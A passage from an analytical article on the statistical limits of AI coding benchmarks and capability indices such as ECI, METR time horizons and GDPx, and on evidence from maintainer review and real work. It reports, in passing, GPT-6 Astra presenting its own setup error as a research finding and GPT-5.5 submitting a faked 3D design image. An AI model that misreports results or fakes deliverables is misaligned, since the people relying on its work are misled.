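| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.1, 32.4% | ±8.5 points |
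| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 65.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 59.1% | ±11.5 points |
| GDPx | 206 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 16.4% | ±5.4 points |

The intervals assume one attempt per task and independent tasks. Repeated attempts would narrow them somewhat.

On FrontierCode 2.0, a patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and Artificial Analysis explains that any other patch scores between 70% and 100%. A model's average score is therefore between 70% and 100% of its pass rate. Fable 5.2 must have passed between 49% and 70% of its attempts, and Fable 5.1 between 32% and 46%. These ranges do not overlap, so the newer model must have passed more often, and better style alone cannot explain its higher score.

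Carbon's 6.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is about four of 66 tasks and could easily be chance. In November, Artificial Analysis replaced that version in its index with Terminal-Bench 4.1, which corrects graders that rejected valid solutions and makes cheating harder. The new version keeps the same 66 tasks, so a lead of that size could still easily be chance.

GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. Its overall lead over Fable 5.2 is only about six tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly over the fields, fewer than twenty concern software engineering, so the judgement about that field may also rest on little evidence. Safeguards also lowered both models' overall scores by blocking some of the work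 in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

The models ranked in a different order again on a more unusual test, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026). Each model had one hour, without internet access, to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The program then played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, most of them competitive programs written by people. Each model did this five times.

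GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won between 37% and 39% of their games. McPheeters calls those three "functionally tied", which is fair, because Argon's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for its average. Opus 5.5's runs were only 8 points apart, so a user who gets one attempt would face more uncertainty with Argon.

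Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranked near the top on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but near the bottom in StarSkirmish. McPheeters suggests that developers may be tuning models for the best-known tests. That could be true, but the two tests also involve different kinds of tasks, and StarSkirmish allows one hour while Terminal-Bench allows eight.

McPheeters also found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between StarSkirmish and Artificial Analysis' general index. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or none at all.

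### Code that models cannot have seen

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks taken from private code that the company licensed from businesses. Because nobody has published the fixes, a model cannot remember them or look them up. In one task, the model must repair a billing service so that each business on a platform charges the right tax. Some businesses set their own rate, some use an outside tax service, and some collect nothing, while certain customers are exempt everywhere. The model has to work out these rules from the code and the connected services.

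Eight models attempted each task eight times, for 640 attempts in all. Most of them ran in their own developer's scaffold.

| Model | Score | Successes in 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2% | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.8% | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.8% | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23.8% | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% | 13 |

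These scores are low for models that lead public benchmarks. Part of the reason may be that the models could not have seen the code, but the tasks are also hard and the instructions brief. Without an equally hard public test for comparison, we can't say how much of the shortfall arose because the models couldn't rely on memory.

The ranking is even less certain, because repeated attempts can't make up for having only ten tasks. If 65% of the variance comes from differences between tasks, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1's score runs from about 14% to 64%.

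Each task in Real-SWE is worth ten points, so Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could come from one task that it solved four more times in eight attempts. For a sign test on the ten tasks to reach significance, one model would have to do better on at least nine of them, assuming no ties. Real-SWE is good evidence that current models still often fail on private business code, at least on these tasks, but very weak evidence about which model a particular business should choose.

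SWE-Bench Pro's private start-up code allows a similar check. A lower score on the private tasks than on the public ones would be consistent with memorisation, but the private projects might also be harder. Comparing two models is more useful, because if they tie on the public tasks and one is well ahead on the private ones, a general difference in difficulty can't easily explain the gap.

FrontierCode offers only part of this protection. Its tasks are private, but the projects are open source, so models may have been trained on the code, and some of the original solutions are on the web. Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as zero if its checks find that the agent looked up the original solution.

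### Artificial Analysis' average of three tests

Since single tests disagree, several organisations combine them. Artificial Analysis' coding index is the plain average of three scores. In September, the tests were DeepSWE, a version of Terminal-Bench, and SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which agents answer questions about how a codebase works. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported scores of about 67 each for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70.

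Four models with a combined score of 67 may not be equally good at any one task. Suppose one model scores 80, 50 and 71 on the three tests, and another scores 50, 80 and 71. Both average 67, but each leads the other by 30 points on one test. A firm that mainly needs bugs fixed would do much better with one of them, and a firm that mainly needs old code explained might do better with the other. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* recommends looking at the separate scores as well as the combined one.

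The tied models also differed greatly in price. GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5 and used a fifth as many tokens as Opus 5. Those differences may well matter more to a buyer than the three-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

Averaging reduces random error, because bad luck on one test can offset good luck on another. The present index uses 132 FrontierCode tasks, 66 from Terminal-Bench and 124 from SWE-Atlas-QnA, with three attempts at each. If 65% of the variance again lies between tasks and two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of a gap is about 1.7 points. A three-point lead like Fable 5.1's would then have a confidence interval from −0.4 to +6.4, so it would fall just short of significance even with 322 tasks.

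Each test counts equally whatever its size, so one Terminal-Bench task has twice the weight of one FrontierCode task. This keeps the larger tests from dominating, but it gives the most weight to tasks from the test with the most sampling error.

Refusals can also lower the average. Coding agents sometimes decline security work, and Artificial Analysis scores a blocked attempt as zero and publishes how often this happens. If 2% of a model's attempts are blocked, refusals could have lowered its index by up to two points, which is two-thirds of the gap between 67 and 70.

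The index is a poor guide to progress over time because the tests in it keep changing. Since May 2026 it has used four versions of Terminal-Bench, and its main test of code changes has changed from a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks to DeepSWE and then to FrontierCode.

### Epoch AI's common scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) allows for such changes by estimating how hard each test is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which applies the logistic curve to whole tests:

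expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is the test's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of model scores. Two models with no tests in common can still be placed on one scale, because other models have scores on both models' tests. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

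We can use the formula to calculate the score gap that a fixed difference in capability would produce on different tests. Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for the ARC-AGI puzzles. The table shows the expected gap between two models that are three ECI points apart.

| Where the two scores lie | Test with a slope of 0.08 | Test with a slope of 0.21 |
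|---|---|---|
| Around 50% | 6.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Around 95% | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |

So the same two models could be one point apart on one test and almost sixteen apart on another, even if neither has any special strength. If two models nearly tie close to the top of a test whose scores rise slowly with capability, that is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

*A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same point in reverse, using a simplified version of the ECI and a hard mathematics test. A score of 50% on the test would place a model at 161.6 on the scale, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would give a higher but much less precise estimate of 176, give or take 4.

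Epoch AI published these general scores and 90% intervals from data of 1 September 2026. They cover the four models from the June comparison.

| Model | General ECI | 90% interval | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 | 54.2% |

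GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were nearly tied in general capability, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead, but Opus 4.8 led by 10.6 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in most generations of Claude, which did better on software tests than their general scores would predict.

The intervals overlap, but that doesn't establish a tie. Each one describes a model's position relative to the two fixed models, and part of the uncertainty is about how far the scale should stretch beyond GPT-5. An error in that stretch would move all the leading models up or down together, affecting their scores much more than the gaps between them. Epoch AI has since changed its method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version allows direct comparisons between models.

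### A lead that reverses on software

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. A software score of 167 means the model does as well on software tests as we would expect from a model with a general score of 167. Lee compares two of the autumn models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | General | Software engineering |
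|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads by two points overall but trails by three on software. Its score of 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, helps explain the difference. Someone who chose a coding model by its overall score would have picked the one that did worse on coding tests.

The three-point gap behind this reversal could be partly noise, because Epoch AI requires only two tests for a software score and one unusual result can move it a good deal. Fable 5.1 also led Astra on Artificial Analysis' coding index and on Real-SWE. None of these leads is conclusive alone, and the measures may share some tests, but all three favour Fable 5.1. Astra was well ahead on StarSkirmish, however, so "better at software" may be too broad a description of Fable 5.1's advantage.

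A more basic limit of a single number is that it cannot show different strengths on different tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives an example from outside coding. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can place people above models for one test and below them for the other, so the paper estimates four separate abilities. The same problem could arise in coding if one model is better at long command-line jobs and another at writing code that maintainers accept.

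Scores on the common scale also change when Epoch AI recalculates it. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Astra at 169, up from 166, and Fable 5.1 at 166, up from 164. New test results or the change of method could explain the increases. They are as large as the gaps between the leading models, so a September score for one model can't be fairly compared with an October score for another.

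The general scale shows fairly clearly that top scores have not levelled off. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Progress seemed to pause after Fable 5 set a record in June, as no model in the 1 September data beat it. Astra then scored 166 in early September, just above the trend line's 165.3. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models topped the scale in November. The scale covers much more than coding, so it can't rule out a slowdown in coding alone.

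### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures ability in human working time instead of points. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each task in its collection, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, a curve of this kind has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. A horizon of four hours does not mean that the model works for four hours or that it can do every four-hour job.

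When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a three-point lead would mean a horizon about 1.5 times as long. The table compares two invented models that have horizons of four and six hours, with *β* set at 0.8.

| Human time for the task | Four-hour horizon | Six-hour horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92.7% | 94.6% | 1.9 points |
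| 1 hour | 75.2% | 80.7% | 5.5 points |
| 4 hours | 50.0% | 58.0% | 8.0 points |
| 16 hours | 24.8% | 31.3% | 6.5 points |

The two models look almost tied on ten-minute repairs, although one can handle jobs 50% longer than the other can. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, so models with nearly tied scores on it could still differ substantially on longer work.

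Time horizons have no upper limit, unlike percentages, but the tasks used to measure them have a maximum length. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take people eight hours, and a model solves six out of ten of them. Its success rate never falls to 50% within the data, so its horizon has to be estimated by extending the curve past eight hours. With *β* at 0.8, six successes imply a horizon of about 13 hours and seven imply about 23, so one more solved task would nearly double the estimate.

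## Evidence from code review and real work

Higher benchmark scores translate only partly into better work as judged by people, and models with nearly tied scores can write code of different quality. The most detailed evidence is a March 2026 study in which METR asked maintainers of real projects to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. The maintainers would have rejected most of them.

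### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check the tests.

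The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would in an ordinary review, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether to accept the patch or request changes, gave their main reason, and rated how close it was to being mergeable. They could not run the project's automated checks. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient towards the models' patches than a real one.

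Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

About 56% of the models' attempts passed the hidden tests. METR's averages imply that the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or nearly 40% of those that passed (roughly 100 of 265 patches). After adjusting for noise in the reviews, the merge rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that about half of the passing patches would not be merged.

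The standard error for "about half" is too small because METR did not include the uncertainty in the 68% human baseline. That baseline comes from 47 gold patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers would merge is about 70% at the low end of that interval and 47% at the high end. The baseline may also be a little too high, since a maintainer could have recognised code that was already in the project.

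Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: some did not fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. METR also tried a looser standard, counting as a success every patch rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches met it, but the models still scored only about half as high as on the tests, so strictness about final details can't explain the whole shortfall.

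### Score gains and near-ties under review

The five models' results show how test scores and reviews can come apart. METR also converted both into time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
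| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Opus 4 produced nine more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but METR found minimal improvement in the share that maintainers would merge. Opus 4 wrote working but poor-quality code for many tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 produced only three more passing patches than Opus 4, but its code quality, which the tests did not measure, was better.

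The last three models were nearly tied on the tests, within three patches of one another, but in review GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The time horizons also rank GPT-5 lower, but METR had to extrapolate its curves beyond most of the data to get them, and it is confident only in the large difference between the two columns. The horizons of two minutes for GPT-5 and eight for Sonnet 4.5 are therefore weak evidence of how far apart the two models were.

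METR's best estimate was also that the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +20 points. The estimate depends heavily on which data are included.

| Data used | How much more slowly the merge rate rose, in points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
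| Only models that led at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn tasks | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx tasks | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest tasks | 23.7 | 10.5 |

On scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the overall result only weak evidence of slower improvement, which seems right because the trend line is fitted to just five models.

Each model had a single attempt in one scaffold and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the style problems reviewers complained about. The merge rates therefore describe first drafts written without feedback, and a team that reviews a model's work and sends it back for revision would probably get more usable code.

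The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. Results from Cognition's FrontierCode, which grades patches by maintainers' written criteria, suggest that models with nearly tied scores can still differ in this way. Claude Opus 5.5 led the model SWE-2 by 4.6 points on version 1.1 and by 21.6 points on the stricter version 2.0.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

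Epoch AI has also run a broader test of whether models could do its employees' jobs. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on work tasks from the organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaders on its capability scale.

Epoch AI had published a similar test of six models in October. According to Mantell and Stewart, it had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research project design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

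Epoch AI scored the models' outputs against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to that point, because they may have met the easier criteria first. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output.

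The two leaders were also only three points apart on the capability scale in October. Their tie on real work is consistent with that small gap, but 11 tasks are too few to establish a tie. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the 95% interval for their average gap would be about ±10 points. The finding that both November leaders fell short is even weaker evidence of how close they were, since two models can miss a standard by very different amounts.

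Hong and colleagues also describe mistakes that don't show up in an average. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart it was asked to make in Epoch AI's style. A cluttered chart is obvious, but a false finding could easily reach readers if nobody checked how the experiment was set up.

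Only part of this work is programming. Models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The average score on such a test could therefore stay flat even while models improve quickly at coding.

Another reason for caution is that Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the model had scored 100% on that task, keeping it would have raised the average from 65% to about 68%. An organisation that keeps removing tasks models can do may see little change in the average even as it gives models more of its work.

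### GDPx and freelance projects

*GDPx*, the test of eleven professional fields from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists one supplier for its software engineering tasks, Datacurve, which also makes DeepSWE. When GDPx launched in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

The models with near-tied totals had different strengths. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that Opus 5.5 did best in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, while Carbon narrowly won software engineering. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law, so those fields did not help distinguish the models. GPT-6.2 Astra took the overall lead later in November, but Kan and colleagues saw software as its weak spot also.

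For someone buying a coding model, the software results are clearly more useful than the total. But if the tasks are spread evenly over the fields, only about 19 are software tasks, each worth more than five points, so a single task could account for Carbon's narrow win. If a model's true success rate on such work were 30%, its score on 19 tasks would have a standard error of about 10 points.

Users' opinions were also inconclusive. Kan and colleagues noted that people on social media were praising Gemini 4 Neon and criticising GPT-6.2 Astra, although Neon scored only 10.1% on GDPx. They attributed this to how pleasant the models are to work with, and to users whose problems were too easy to show the difference between them. They may be right, and they also found OpenAI's newest models unpleasant to use. But the users may also have judged the models correctly for their own work, which GDPx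 does not sample.

The Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, gives a longer record. Import AI (2026) reports that the best model in October 2025 successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, and the best model in July 2026 completed 16.1%. Three recent models scored as follows.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 69.2% |
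| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 58.6% |

The models rank in the same order on both, and the best one completed almost twice as many freelance projects as the second. This is fairly good evidence that the progress of mid-2026 extended beyond coding benchmarks, but weaker evidence about coding itself, because the projects include architecture, animation and audio as well as web applications. Improved scaffolds may also account for part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that its testers now run each model in the strongest commercial scaffold for its family.

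The same post gives a reason to keep human graders despite their inconsistency. GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D design, and catching the fake required opening the project and inspecting its geometry. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the design software would miss it. But human grading is slow and expensive, which helps explain why tests of this kind tend to have few tasks.

### Equal success rates, unequal results

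Even if two models succeed equally often, one may be a much better choice. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a framework for building websites, published results for 17 models with 63 runs each. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 runs, or 92%. Fable 5.1's runs cost $75 in total, or $1.29 per success, and took a median of 5.4 minutes. Opus 5's runs cost $120 in total, or $2.07 per success, and took a median of 9.7 minutes.

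Fable 5.1 looks like the obvious choice on these figures, but consistency and the size of the mistakes could change that. In an invented example, models A and B have the same costs and times as the two real models. Each attempts 21 tasks three times and fails five of its 63 runs. A's failures are on five different tasks, while B fails one task three times and another twice.

Suppose also that a programmer paid $100 an hour needs 20 minutes to fix a failure that is caught immediately. One of A's failures goes unnoticed at first, corrupts some customer records and takes ten hours to repair.

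| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 58 of 63 | 58 of 63 |
| Median time per run | 5.4 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Tasks solved at least once | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Tasks solved all three times | 16 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Cost of the runs | $75 | $120 |
| Cost of repairing failures | $1,133 | $167 |
| Total cost | $1,208 | $287 |

A team that checks every result and can try again might prefer A, which is faster and solves every task at least once. If the model works unattended, the team would do better with B, because B fails mostly on two tasks, which the team can learn not to give it. The one serious mistake also far outweighs what A saves on its runs. A resolve rate counts that mistake the same as a patch with a harmless typo.

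Models that are equally good at routine work may also differ on harder jobs. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one commentator's impression, though it is what we would expect from time-horizon curves for two models of somewhat different ability.

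### Usage data and field experiments

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of small samples. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and judged whether the user had achieved the goal. Verified success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation.

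Over those seven months, success rates rose for people in software jobs and for everyone else. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task, based on freelance prices, rose by 27%. Much of this happened while the best SWE-bench Verified score was rising slowly, which is some evidence that the models, or the product around them, were becoming more useful during the supposed plateau.

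Anthropic's study can't show how much of the change came from better models, because users may also have become more skilled or brought different work. Debugging fell as a share of sessions, but the number of debugging sessions may have risen. If total sessions doubled from 100 to 200, for example, debugging sessions would have risen from 33 to 38. Anthropic did not observe whether people kept the code, and it studied its own product, using its own model as the judge.

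The analysis doesn't compare named models, and comparing them by their users' success rates would be misleading anyway. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users with at least intermediate expertise did so in 28% to 33%. Suppose two products contain equally good models, but novices make up 40% of the first product's users and 10% of the second's. If novices succeed in 15% of sessions and other users in 30%, the first product's success rate would be 24% and the second's 28.5%, a gap due entirely to the mix of users.

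Field experiments can remove this bias by assigning tasks at random. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. Leading models could then resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising now that maintainers have rejected so many passing patches. But the experiment compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't rank models.

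An experiment that compared two near-tied models by time saved would have to be very large, because programming tasks vary so much in length. If about two-thirds of tasks take between 45% and 220% of the typical time, and each task goes to one model or the other at random, detecting a 20% difference in speed with 80% power would take about 300 tasks per model. Detecting a 5% difference would take about 4,200 per model.

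Few teams could finish that many before the models changed. Sonnet 4.5 was about six months old when METR published its merge study, and the lead on GDPx passed from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra within four weeks of the launch.
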